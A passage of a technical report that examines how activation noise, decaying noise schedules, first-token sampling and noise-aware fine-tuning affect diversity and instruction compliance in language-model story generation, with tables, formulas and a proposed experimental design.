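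Untrained noise would cause smaller losses than these. Training the strengths made random directions effective at steering the model, raising accuracy on some target tasks by 50 points or more. Random directions at a constant strength changed most scores by only a few points, and the average score for general instructions rose by 1 point. This isn't strong evidence that untrained noise is harmless to instruction following, because Hsu and colleagues chose each constant strength for its benefit to the target task and so may have settled on mild ones. The prompts also left out task-specific instructions, so many scores had little room to fall.

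A test on a vision-language model also found little damage. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) replaced vectors meant to improve reasoning with random ones of the same length. Average accuracy was 66.4% with the random vectors and 66.6% with no added vector. Like most such benchmarks, the test measures whether answers are correct, not whether they satisfy several requirements at once.

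Settings that largely preserve scores on one kind of test can still lower them on another. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using settings intended to lose no more than 3 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice benchmarks. At the same settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. With only 64 problems per condition, the fall was clear in just 14 of 56 conditions. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%, and the increase closely followed the relative dose.

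Raj used directions learned from examples of particular behaviours. For its random controls, the study measured only whether those behaviours changed, so it doesn't show how much random noise would reduce capability. Its warning about measurement still applies, because someone tuning activation noise on short questions could easily choose a level that damages longer answers.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested something closer to random noise throughout a network. They rounded the input to every linear layer to four bits and compared the damage with that from Gaussian noise of the same size. At the best rounding settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10% to 23%. The models mostly lost rare facts, and the Gaussian noise removed the same kind of fact.

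Noise did less harm when the prompt contained the answer. On CoQA, where the answer is in a short passage, scores fell by at most 6% at those settings. This is mildly encouraging for constraints, since a word limit is also a short piece of text in the prompt. Scores on long documents fell by 8% to 15%, so models may follow a requirement less reliably when it is in a long prompt. Noise is more likely to impair knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply, such as which Arabic words suit a six-year-old in a particular region.

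### How close models are to failing

Noise matters more when a model barely meets a requirement without it. Dong and colleagues show that small changes to a prompt can make a model fail an instruction it had followed. GPT-5 was the most reliable of 46 models in their ten-version test but still lost 18.3% of its original score, while Qwen3-0.6B lost 61.8%. People are more likely to add activation noise to smaller models, because they can run them locally and access their internals.

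Accuracy on the original prompts only partly predicts whether a model will pass every version of a prompt. Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th on IFEval but 7th when it had to pass all ten versions. A noise experiment therefore needs to measure compliance under noise, because a high score on the original prompts doesn't guarantee it.

Word-count instructions are especially fragile. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 48 writing tasks with limits from 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many tasks it had passed, even though the new limit was looser. Requests for "around" a given number of words were even harder. The results suggest that small disturbances could undo many of the model's successes, although rewording differs from random noise because it changes what the model reads.

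The most effective remedy Dong and colleagues tested was to generate several answers and reject the bad ones. With this method, Qwen3-4B became more reliable than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the strongest open model in their comparison. The same method could offset a modest loss of compliance from noise if a program or judge can recognise the failures and the model produces enough good answers.

### Which requirements are most at risk

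*XTC* (2026), a paper on a sampling method, points out that many tokens needed to satisfy an instruction are nearly certain, with a probability above 90%. Activation noise may disrupt these tokens less than high temperature does. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99% and a single wrong one has 1%, so their raw scores differ by about 4.6. A temperature of 1.8 shrinks this gap to 2.6 and raises the chance of an error to 7%. If noise instead moves the gap up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1, the average chance of an error rises only to about 1.6%. The same noise would often reverse the order of two words with nearly equal scores.

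This could explain why the plot varies under noise while the model still mostly follows the constraints. But nobody has measured how far the noise in the story experiment moves the scores, and much larger shifts would erase the advantage. Noise can also disrupt the computation that makes the right token nearly certain, for example by distorting the model's estimate of how many words it has written.

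How often a requirement can fail and whether later text can repair the failure should also matter. The table applies this reasoning to the seven constraints in the Arabic stories.

| Requirement | Where it can fail | Can later text repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Present tense | At every verb | No |
| Vocabulary that suits local children | At almost every word | No |
| Exactly one proper noun | Wherever a new name could appear | A missing name, but not an extra one |
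| No more than 60 words | When the story should end | No |
| No stereotypes | Anywhere, though probably rarely | Seldom |
| Both a boy and a girl | By omission | Yes |
| Beginning, dilemma and resolution | Mostly by omission | Yes, while there are words left |

If noise raises the chance of a wrong tense from 0.1% to 1% per verb, the chance that a story with ten verbs fails rises from 1% to almost 10%. It is less serious if the model has not yet introduced a girl the prompt asked for, because the instruction stays intact in the cache and the model can still introduce her in the last sentence.

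A model also can't repair a mistake in an exact format or copy. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return a JSON object with a document unchanged in one field and edited in two others. They note that a model steered too strongly can alter the copy or produce invalid JSON well before its text becomes nonsensical. They steered along chosen directions, not random ones, but a misplaced bracket makes the JSON invalid whether steering or random noise caused it.

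Instructions not to use a word may be most sensitive to noise in the later layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested such instructions by replacing the residual stream at one position with the stream from a run without the instruction. In cases where the model had obeyed, doing this in any of the first 18 layers changed almost nothing, because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. In the last two layers, it raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.24 and 0.38. Random noise would remove the suppression less precisely, and using the same σ in every block often adds less noise relative to the activations in the later layers. But if noise does weaken the suppression there, few or no layers remain to restore it.

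Khalid and colleagues have already checked each constraint separately, so they could test part of this reasoning without generating new stories. If it is right, the extra violations in Jais and Phi-4-mini should mostly be wrong tenses, unsuitable words, too many names and stories that run too long, with few missing characters or endings.

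## Confining the noise to the first tokens

Khalid and colleagues do not keep the noise at full strength for a whole story. They shrink it as the model writes, so that the opening varies while the middle and the end come from clean decoding. Their decay schedule multiplies σ by a factor δ, which depends on the decoding step *t* and the decay horizon *T*:

$$\delta(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi \cdot \min(t, T)}{T}\right)$$

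The factor starts at 1, falls slowly at first and fastest halfway, and stays at 0 from the horizon onwards. The paper also gives a recursive rule, σ(*t*) = σ(*t* − 1)·δ(*t*), so each step shrinks the noise left by the previous step. The table compares the two rules for a horizon of 100 tokens.

| Token | Noise left, plain formula | Noise left, recursive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 98% | 91% |
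| 25 | 85% | 25% |
| 30 | 79% | 9% |
| 50 | 50% | almost none |
| 75 | 15% | almost none |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

The recursive rule is probably a slip in notation, because the definitions of embedding noise, attention-output noise and residual-stream noise all multiply a fixed σ by δ(*t*). But code that followed it literally would produce a much shorter burst of noise.

The horizon matters even more, but Khalid and colleagues do not report it. If an Arabic word averages two tokens, a 60-word story has about 120 tokens.

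| Horizon | Noise at token 60 | Noise at token 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 35% | 0% |
| 300 | 90% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |

With a horizon of 1,000 tokens, the schedule would hardly differ from constant noise. Khalid and colleagues want the middle and conclusion to be decoded without noise, which suggests a horizon of about 40 tokens, but nobody can reproduce the experiment exactly without knowing the actual horizon.

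Attention-scaled noise may not fade. Khalid and colleagues present the decay as a general feature of their method, but their formula for attention-scaled noise multiplies σ only by the attention score. If the code matches the formula, this is the closest the study comes to testing constant noise. Stories generated with it broke an average of 3.39 constraints across the five models, compared with 3.31 under residual-stream noise, so the missing decay seems to have done little harm. However, the two methods also add noise at different places and strengths, which could hide an effect of timing.

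### The argument for an early burst

The argument for decaying the noise depends on three claims: early tokens fix the plot, compliance depends mostly on later tokens, and decoding without noise restores any compliance the noise damaged. A 60-word story in the present tense, with one proper name and a resolved ending, is a good test of all three. The token positions below are rough guesses for a 120-token story.

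| What the story settles | Around token | Noise, horizon 100 | Noise, horizon 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the first verb | 3 | over 99% | 98% |
| The proper name | 5 | 99% | 93% |
| The dilemma | 40 | 65% | 0% |
| The resolution | 90 | 2% | 0% |
| Stopping within 60 words | 115 | 0% | 0% |

The opening only partly determines the plot. If the first sentence is "Rima finds a kitten under the stairs", the story will probably be about the kitten, but the kitten may be hungry, lost or stuck. With a horizon of 30 tokens, the noise is already off when the model generates the problem, around token 40. A short horizon therefore varies the characters and setting directly, but affects the problem and its solution only through them.

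The claim about compliance holds for only some requirements. Length and ending depend on late tokens. The name and the tense come up in the first sentence, where decay gives almost no protection. Format and language often depend on the opening too. The Arabic prompt forbids headings, and a heading would come before anything else. A JSON answer has to open with the right bracket, and a model that starts in English will probably continue in English.

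When no noise is added during prompt processing, the model chooses the first token from undisturbed probabilities. A requirement that depends only on that token is therefore as safe as in ordinary sampling, but one that depends on the second or third token is exposed to nearly the full noise.

Decoding the remaining tokens without noise can only fix failures that later text can still correct. It can add a missing resolution, but it can't remove a second name or a past-tense verb. An early error may also lead to more of the same kind, such as further past-tense verbs, because the model conditions on what it has already written.

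Decay therefore protects the requirements that were easiest to repair anyway. It should still reduce the total number of slips, because fewer tokens get strong noise. If the risk at each token is proportional to the noise, a horizon of 100 tokens would prevent about 58% of the slips that constant noise causes over 120 tokens. That proportionality is a guess, and decay would prevent more slips if weak noise does no harm.

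### What remains after the noise stops

The noise still affects the output after it is switched off. When the schedule reaches zero at token 100, the model has already written 100 tokens, some of which it would not have chosen without noise. Every later token depends on these tokens and on their stored keys and values, which the model computed from noisy activations.

Attention-output noise doesn't change entries already in the cache, but it does affect new ones, because the next block computes and stores the token's key and value from the noisy vector. Khalid and colleagues write that this noise leaves the cache intact, which is true only of the existing entries. Residual-stream noise affects new entries in the same way. For the noised token, only the first block's key and value stay clean, because they come straight from the token's embedding.

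Unlike fresh noise, which changes at every step, a stored error also stays the same. If noise has distorted the key for "Rima", the model uses the same distorted key each time it looks up the name. Errors matter less when attention is spread out. A head that averages 25 tokens evenly reduces independent errors in their values to about a fifth, while a head that attends to a single name receives that token's full error. Counting words or tracking who has appeared could be less accurate even after the horizon, since both use the stored entries.

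*Deep Random Micro-Glitch Sampling*, the 2024 code that rotates activations, includes a function called `cold_shower` that cleans the noise from the cache after a set number of tokens, or on request while the model is waiting for the user. Its developer notes that stored noise could in theory make side effects worse over time, because the model reads noisy entries and then adds more noise. The model has to pause during the cleaning, presumably to process the text again without noise. The developer finds the function unnecessary in practice but gives no measurements.

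For a short story, the cleaning would take very little compute, since a model can process 100 existing tokens in a single pass. It would replace the noisy keys and values with those a run without noise would compute for the same words. It would not change the words, so any second name would remain.

### Small disturbances that grow along the answer

The story experiment has no condition with constant noise, so it can't show whether decay helps. The stories from Jais and Phi-4-mini broke more constraints despite the decay, but they might have broken still more without it. The remaining evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from a different kind of model.

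A looped language model runs the same block of layers several times for each token. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the prompt's activations before the loop began, but not to the answer's. They used greedy decoding, so any difference from the run without noise came from the noise. The table shows how often the two runs had the same most likely token at the same position when the noise vector was a quarter as long as the activation vector it was added to.

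| Models | First answer token | After 40 tokens | After 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 92–98% | 58–72% | 26–48% |
| LoopUS | 99.6% | 36% | 9% |

The internal states also differed from their clean counterparts, by 5% to 12% at the first answer token and by 33% to 48% after 40 tokens. Olszowiec and colleagues attribute this growth to the changed words that accumulate, because each one alters the context for every later word.

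These figures overstate the difference in content, because one extra word shifts everything after it and makes matching text count as mismatched. On three sets of safety prompts, the same noise changed the share of fluent, on-topic answers by at most two percentage points. A small early disturbance can evidently lead to a different answer of similar quality, which is the aim of the decay schedule.

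The experiment gives weaker evidence on whether decoding without noise undoes the effect of earlier noise. Ouro and LoopUS receive the prompt only once, so the noise distorts the prompt's representation, and the model uses that distorted representation throughout the answer. Khalid and colleagues deliberately avoid distorting the prompt. At a much higher dose, with noise vectors twice as long as the activation vectors, Ouro-1.4B often misinterpreted the request, and its refusal rate on safety prompts fell from 73% to 25%.

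Huginn, another looped model, is a closer match because it receives the prompt again in every pass through the loop. Noise is added only to the random state from which the loop starts. Runs with and without noise began with almost the same probabilities, which drifted apart as the answers did. After 120 tokens, the distance between their predictions was about 0.55 on a measure with a maximum of 0.69. The share of broken answers stayed between 10% and 14%, compared with 10% without noise, even though the noise was 4 to 50 times as large as the starting state. Huginn is trained from random starting states, so ordinary models would not tolerate noise this large.

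Across the looped models that re-read the prompt, answers to factual questions changed least. Olszowiec and colleagues suggest that noise has the most effect where the prompt constrains the answer least, as in creative tasks. This would be ideal for stories, since the plot would vary while the story still met the prompt's requirements. However, they compared the words of the answers and did not check whether the answers met each constraint.

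### Randomising only the first token

Several methods limit ordinary sampling randomness to the start of an answer. They don't change the activations, so they test early variation without the problem of a noisy cache.

FIRE sampling is the most extreme example. In *Flaming-hot Initiation with Regular Execution Sampling for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) draw the first token at a very high temperature from a short list of likely candidates, then sample the rest normally. They chose the first token because it is often an empty word such as "Sure" or "So", whereas sampling at that temperature after "1+2=" could easily produce a wrong answer such as 4.

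On MATH, a set of competition questions, the change raised the average number of distinct final answers in Qwen2-7B's 40 attempts at each problem from 7.44 to 9.03. The chance that at least one attempt was right rose from 76.6% to 79.1%. The drawback was clearer on programming tasks.

| Qwen2-7B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks | Ordinary sampling | FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt is correct | 61.2% | 50.6% |
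| At least one of ten is correct | 82.8% | 86.6% |

FIRE helps a user who can test ten programs and keep the best one, but hurts a user who needs every program to work. Someone who wants fifty usable stories is closer to the second case. The loss was smaller in mathematics, where accuracy on a single attempt fell by one to two points in three of four comparisons and rose by almost four points in the other. One possible reason is that the first token of a program may already be part of the code, whereas a worked solution can open with "Let's" or "To" and reach the same result.

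Chen and colleagues also moved the hot token to later sentences. At the start of the answer, it raised the success rate over ten attempts by 3.6 points, compared with 0.6 in the second sentence and 1.2 in the third. This supports varying the answer early, but later randomness can also help if it is applied where the answer goes wrong. Placing the hot token at the first sentence that a checking model judged to be wrong raised the success rate by 2.5 points.

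Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forced each of the 20 most likely first tokens and let the model finish as usual. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the top candidate had an average probability of 65% and the twentieth about 0.001%, yet accuracy fell only from 87.69% to 85.41%. The gap was at most 6.3 points across nine pairings of model and dataset. The answers were more varied than under ordinary sampling, even with their first tokens removed.

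This result shows a weakness of activation noise with a clean prompt, which leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B, the most likely first token on GSM8K had a probability of 99.5%. If the first token is similarly predictable for story prompts, nearly all of a model's stories will start with the same token, however strong the noise is. Kim and No also tried their method at the second token while training a small model on GSM8K. Accuracy was 84.5% with ordinary sampling, 85.3% when they applied the method at the second token and 86.3% when they applied it at the first. The differences are small, but repeated runs of the main comparison varied by only about 0.3 points.

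A natural remedy would be to spread the stories over several first tokens and add activation noise from there. This would need some care, because a story's first token can already conflict with an instruction. The traditional Arabic opening *kan ya ma kan*, the equivalent of "once upon a time", begins with a past-tense verb. If its first token is among the 20 candidates, some stories will break the tense requirement at once. Kim and No found no loss on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, but they tested only models they had finished training, with ordinary decoding. They did not measure compliance while the first token was being varied.

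Xu and colleagues ran the only test of FIRE on creative writing found for this report. They asked two models for 30 texts per prompt, each about 800 words long, and scored the texts' quality and diversity of meaning out of 100.

| Model and task | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stories from a prompt | 30.2 → 40.9 | 36.1 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, continuing a book | 18.5 → 28.6 | 32.2 → 34.9 |
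| Llama-3.1-8B, stories from a prompt | 29.9 → 39.1 | 36.0 → 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continuing a book | 16.7 → 28.9 | 28.1 → 35.9 |

Both scores rose in all four cases, which is good evidence that an early change can spread through a long text without spoiling it. The gain in quality is hard to explain, though, because it is not obvious how a random first token would improve the next 800 words. That gain needs replication, ideally with prompts that set checkable requirements.

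### Cooling the temperature as the answer grows

Exploratory annealed decoding lowers the temperature gradually, which makes it the closest sampling counterpart to a decay schedule. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let it Calm*, set the temperature τ at token *t* to

$$\tau_t = \max\left(1 + \tau_{\max} - e^{t/d},\ \tau_{\min}\right)$$

They designed it for training models on problems with checkable answers, but also tested it on Qwen2.5 models without further training. They had each model answer many times and took the majority answer. For most numbers of attempts, this answer was right more often than with a fixed temperature. The maximum temperature was 1.2, the minimum was 0.1 and *d* was 25, so the formula gives 1.2 at the start, 0.98 at token 5, 0.71 at token 10, and 0.1 from token 19 onwards.

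So the temperature starts only slightly higher than usual, and sampling is close to greedy for almost the whole answer. The benefit could come as much from the low temperature later on as from the higher temperature at the start. The listed baselines used fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, and didn't include a constant 0.1 or a schedule that starts at 1.0 and then cools. Activation noise with decay returns to ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, so it lacks this low-temperature phase. Lowering the temperature after the noise fades might help the stories as well, and would be easy to add. But the temperature can also be too low. Yang and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.8 when training a 7-billion-parameter model because very low temperatures led to plausible but wrong solutions.

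They argue for early randomness because a model is most uncertain at the start and each new token narrows the choice. They found this pattern in Llama-3-8B's answers to exam questions. In another test, answers that branched off early gave better majority votes than answers that branched off late. They also say information theory implies that uncertainty falls, which is too strong. More context can't increase the average uncertainty about a given token, but the next token is a different one and may be much harder to predict. In a story, for example, the choice of the child's name may be far more open than the word before it. Gemma4, a tuned model, departs far from the pattern because its first token is nearly certain.

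Yang and colleagues also do the opposite of FIRE with the first tokens, holding them at a temperature of 1.0 to avoid disturbing stock phrases that the model has learned to open with. An activation-noise schedule could similarly keep the noise at zero for the first few tokens and then apply it at full strength. This might protect format and language with little loss of variety, although the results from first-token methods suggest that variety is easiest to add at the opening.

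### Fewer disturbed tokens do not guarantee compliance

*Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) compared several schedules for the strength of activation steering during an answer. It found that steering that weakened as the answer went on was best at keeping the text fluent while still having its effect. The right starting strength varied a lot between the properties being steered, such as language and safety.

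This may be because repeated pushes accumulate. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how steering at successive tokens can move activations away from their natural range and lead to repetitive text. Random noise has no constant direction, so it should accumulate more slowly, but it can still build up through the stored entries.

But fluency and compliance can respond differently. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic language at either every token or a fraction of them, and had two models judge its answers to general instructions. A win rate of 50% means the judges rated the steered answers as good as the unsteered ones.

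| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5-mini as judge | Win rate, Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| 20% | 27.2 | 39.6% | 42.3% |
| All | 48.6 | 38.4% | 39.6% |

Steering only a fifth of the tokens removed more than 80% of the rise in perplexity, but win rates recovered by only one to three points. Disturbing a few tokens was apparently enough to cause most of the harm to the answers. The steered tokens were not specifically the first ones, and steering towards a particular tone may lower a judge's ratings in ways that random noise would not. Still, the result suggests that fluent endings don't prove that decaying the noise has restored compliance.

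### An experiment that would decide the matter

The missing comparison needs a constant-noise condition matched to the decaying noise in total amount, as well as one at the same σ. Constant noise at the same σ adds more noise in total, so if it broke more constraints, either the timing or the amount could be responsible. For a 120-token story and a horizon of 100, constant noise at 56% of full strength has the same total squared size as the decaying noise. With the study's scaling factor of 0.175, the constant factor would be about 0.098.

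| Condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No noise | The baseline |
| Cosine decay, with horizons of 30 and 100 | The proposal, and how much the horizon matters |
| Constant noise at full strength | Whether decay helps at all |
| Constant noise at 56% | Whether timing matters once the total dose is equal |
| The horizon-100 schedule in reverse, from clean to full noise | Whether early noise is better than late noise |
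| Decay after five clean tokens | Whether protecting the opening preserves format, name and tense |

Every condition should use residual-stream noise, a clean prompt and the same sampling settings. Detecting a change of 0.2 broken constraints per story requires about 400 stories in each of the seven sets, or 2,800 in total, compared with 1,750 in the original experiment. At least one model should meet most of the requirements without noise, so that there is room for compliance to fall. The results should list each constraint separately, along with the share of stories that meet all of them, the Vendi score and the position of the first error.

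Decay would be worth using if it broke fewer constraints than the weaker constant noise and produced stories at least as varied. If the reversed schedule did equally well, the benefit would come only from adding less noise in total. Judging by where each requirement comes up in a story, decay will most likely improve adherence to the length and ending requirements but have little effect on names and tense.

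A test that needs less compute could isolate the effect of noise in the cache. An experimenter would stop several hundred stories written under noise at the horizon, then finish each one twice from the same words and with the same random seed, once with the noisy cache and once with a clean cache recomputed from the text. Since the openings are identical, any consistent difference in length, ending or quality must come from the stored keys and values. If there is none, the `cold_shower` developer was right that cleaning the cache is unnecessary, and any harm that remains after the noise stops comes from the words already written.

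## Models trained to use the noise

The models in the story experiment had not been trained with activation noise. Fine-tuning with noise can teach a model either to give the same answer whatever the noise, which was the aim of most early work, or to give a different good answer for each noise sample.

### Training a model to withstand noise

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added noise to the token embeddings while fine-tuning models on example answers. LLaMA-2-7B's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests, rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. NEFTune uses noise only in training, so it is not a way of varying the output.

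One explanation is that the noise acts as a regulariser, something that discourages a model from fitting its training data too sharply. Xu and colleagues derive the effect for small noise. If *L*(*E*) is the loss with clean embeddings *E*, the average loss with noise of standard deviation σ is approximately

$$L(E) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \text{tr}(H_i)$$

where *H*ᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to embedding *i*, and its trace measures how sharply the loss curves around that embedding. Training with noise therefore also flattens the loss, which makes the model less sensitive to the noise.

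Latent paraphrasing, which Kang and colleagues published in 2024, adds noise to the hidden states of a model's early layers during fine-tuning. This in effect creates paraphrases of the training examples, which help the model retain new facts. Khalid and colleagues call it the earlier work most comparable to their own. It reportedly varied the meaning more than rewording the text did, which led them to try similar noise while a model generates text.

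Only one of these training studies, *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025), measured instruction following with checkable requirements. It added noise to the hidden states of selected layers, usually three, while fine-tuning on 832 simple questions and answers. Its loss also penalises the model when two noisy passes over the same text give different predictions, which explicitly trains the model to ignore the noise. The table shows the resulting models' IFEval scores.

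| Model | Fine-tuned without noise | Fine-tuned with noise | Noise runs that beat the run without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.46% | 10.17–14.42% | 17 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37.52% | 29.21–39.37% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.98% | 8.87–10.91% | 1 of 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.69% | 6.47–7.95% | 0 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.16% | 12.20–14.60% | 0 of 4 |

Mistral's average gain is 1.2 percentage points, or six or seven of IFEval's 541 prompts. The 17 successes in 20 comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because all 20 use the same run without noise, and an unusually low score on that run would make most of them succeed. The noise runs also used extra loss terms, so the noise may not have caused the gain. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B did worse than the baseline in every noise run. Training with hidden-state noise evidently doesn't ruin instruction following, but it doesn't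 consistently improve it either. The scores don't measure how well these models would follow instructions with noise switched on while they generate text.

### Training a model to respond to noise

PRISM, a method by Xu and colleagues, adds noise during both training and use, aiming for each noise sample to lead to a different good answer.

PRISM adds noise to embeddings, not to the residual stream, and only to the embeddings of special tokens, the markers that show where the text and each speaker's turn begin and end. These markers are in the prompt, which the model processes only once with the usual key-value cache, so a single noise sample stays in the cache for the whole answer. Khalid and colleagues instead add no noise to the prompt and draw new noise at every answer token.

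For stories, PRISM uses a σ of 0.005. Qwen2.5-7B's embeddings have 3,584 coordinates, so the noise vector has a norm of 0.005 × √3584, or about 0.30. The embeddings have an average norm of about 0.79, which makes the relative dose 0.38. This is more than twice the 0.175 used in the story experiment, although PRISM adds the noise at only a few tokens and before the first block.

The training data matters as much as the noise. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 prompts, collected answers from eight larger models and discarded the poor ones. They grouped the remaining answers by meaning and chose four per prompt that covered as many groups as possible. If *A*(*x*) is the set of chosen answers to prompt *x*, and *N* is the noise added to its embeddings *E*ₓ, training minimises

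$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim A(x),\; N}\left[-\log p(y \mid E_x + N)\right]$$

The loss has two parts. The first is small when the model gives most of its probability to the four good answers as a group, and the second is small when it gives a high probability to the particular answer *y* that came up. The second part is meant to teach the model to choose an answer based on the noise, which it can learn to do because it sees the same prompt with different answers and different noise.

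But this objective doesn't reward a model for using the noise to select an answer. The training procedure draws the noise independently of the answer, so the noise carries no information about it. A model that ignores the noise and gives each of the four answers a probability of 25% has an average loss of log 4, or 1.39. A model that uses the noise to pick one answer, giving it 85% and the others 5% each, has an average loss of 2.29, because its pick matches the training answer only a quarter of the time.

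Xu and colleagues argue that the two kinds of solution have nearly the same expected loss, but by this arithmetic they do not. They acknowledge that ignoring the noise is optimal. They also acknowledge that they observed the selecting behaviour in experiments and did not derive it, so the case for PRISM depends on its results.

### Noise in training, in use, in both and in neither

Xu and colleagues used the same models and tasks as for FIRE. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote stories and continued books, with 100 prompts for each task. Diversity is embedding distance times 100, and quality is a score out of 100 from language-model judges. The table gives the results for stories.

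| Training answers | Noise in training | Noise in use | Qwen diversity | Qwen quality | Llama diversity | Llama quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at random | No | No | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| Four at random | No | Yes | 33.4 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| Four at random | Yes | Yes | 36.8 | 42.2 | 35.7 | 45.9 |
| Four chosen for variety | No | No | 40.1 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| Four chosen for variety | Yes | No | 37.7 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 46.6 |
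| Four chosen for variety | Yes | Yes | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

In the ordinarily fine-tuned models (the first two rows), switching noise on increased diversity and reduced quality, and the same happened when these models continued books. Across the four combinations of model and task, diversity rose by 2.5 to 7.8 points and quality fell by 3.2 to 6.5. In the noise-trained models (the last two rows), switching noise on raised diversity by 2.8 to 3.7 points and quality by 2.1 to 5.6.

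The models in that comparison differ in both training noise and training data, because the ordinary models learned from randomly chosen answers and the noise-trained models from varied ones. The models in the second and third rows differ only in training noise. There, training with noise raised the quality of stories written under noise by 1.7 points for Qwen and 10.7 for Llama, and it also raised quality on the book task. Diversity stayed about the same or increased. A model can apparently learn to write well under noise that would otherwise harm its writing.

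Little of the variety in the fourth row depends on noise. Fine-tuning on varied answers without noise brought Qwen's diversity to 40.1, and noise in both training and use added only 1.3 points. Oddly for a method meant to add variety, quality gained much more, rising by 9.2 points in this case and by 4.3 to 4.5 in the other three.

A mismatch between training and use could explain this. Each model writes best under the conditions it was trained in, without noise for the ordinary models and with noise for the noise-trained ones. If that is the explanation, the noise need not select anything. It disturbs the model as any noise would, and the noise-trained models have learned to write well despite it.

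An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by generating many stories from one noise vector with different sampling seeds. If the noise selects a plot, those stories should resemble one another much more than stories from different noise vectors do. One example from Xu and colleagues is suggestive but can't settle the question, because that comparison also changed the training answers along with the noise. Given a prompt about a mysterious letter in a grandmother's attic, the ordinarily fine-tuned Qwen wrote nearly the same sentimental plot in nine of ten stories. PRISM's ten stories included a time loop, a thriller about an old crime and a quiet story about a forgotten apology.

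Xu and colleagues also varied the amount of noise for Qwen's stories.

| Noise relative to a typical embedding | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 37.1 |
| 8% | 32.2 | 38.9 |
| 38% | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| 76% | 43.6 | 45.3 |
| 380% | 45.7 | 34.0 |

Diversity keeps rising as more noise is added, while quality peaks and then falls. The results at low noise are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The row without noise has a diversity of 30.2, the same as the original Qwen model before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the varied answers without noise gave 40.1, so adding 8% noise to the same training should not bring diversity down to 32.2. The two experiments must differ in a way that the description omits. The decline in quality at high noise is easier to believe, because noise nearly four times as large as an embedding leaves little of the original marker.

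Research on other kinds of model gives mixed support. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) compared the same four combinations in an image generator, adding noise to the prompt's embeddings. Training with noise made the images more varied, even when the noise was switched off afterwards, but adding noise only after training had no noticeable effect. *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) added noise to the prompt while training diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps. This improved accuracy and diversity on combinatorial puzzles and the quality of summaries, but it did not improve open-ended dialogue.

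### What this implies for untrained noise

PRISM's results suggest that adding noise to a model that has not trained with it can lower quality, but they don't show that residual-stream noise must do so. The ordinarily fine-tuned models received a larger relative amount of noise, and it was added to the prompt before the first block. In the story experiment, embedding noise also did badly, while residual-stream noise preserved the quality of ALLaM's and Fanar's stories. Residual-stream noise lowered quality in the other three models, where training with noise might help.

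The obvious next step is to fine-tune a model with residual-stream noise at the strength that will be used in practice. *NoiseFormer* (2026) proposes a related approach, a transformer that learns how much noise to add to the attention heads in every layer. It reports more varied output than ordinary transformers produce and suggests that the noise ends up setting a text's mood or style. Fine-tuning would remove one advantage of activation noise, that it works on a model without further training. But the extra training is modest, since PRISM uses a single pass over about 40,000 answers.

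None of these results measure how well the models follow instructions. PRISM's judges scored the writing against a general rubric, and the prompts set a scenario and a target length but no list of requirements. A story can score well on such a rubric and still use two proper names when the prompt allows only one. The rise in quality score from 45.4 to 51.0 therefore doesn't show that the model followed instructions better.

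PRISM could be adapted to train for compliance, because its loss favours whatever the chosen answers have in common. Xu and colleagues filtered those answers by a quality score. Keeping only answers that meet every requirement in the prompt would train the model to meet requirements under noise. This seems a more direct way to restore compliance than reducing the noise, but it needs prompts with checkable requirements and several compliant answers to each.

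### Randomness fixed before the first word

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) train models to use a different kind of random input. Their method, seed-conditioning, puts a string of random characters in front of every training example. The trained model then gets a new random string each time it generates output. The strings are unrelated to the training examples, so this training raises the same theoretical puzzle as PRISM.

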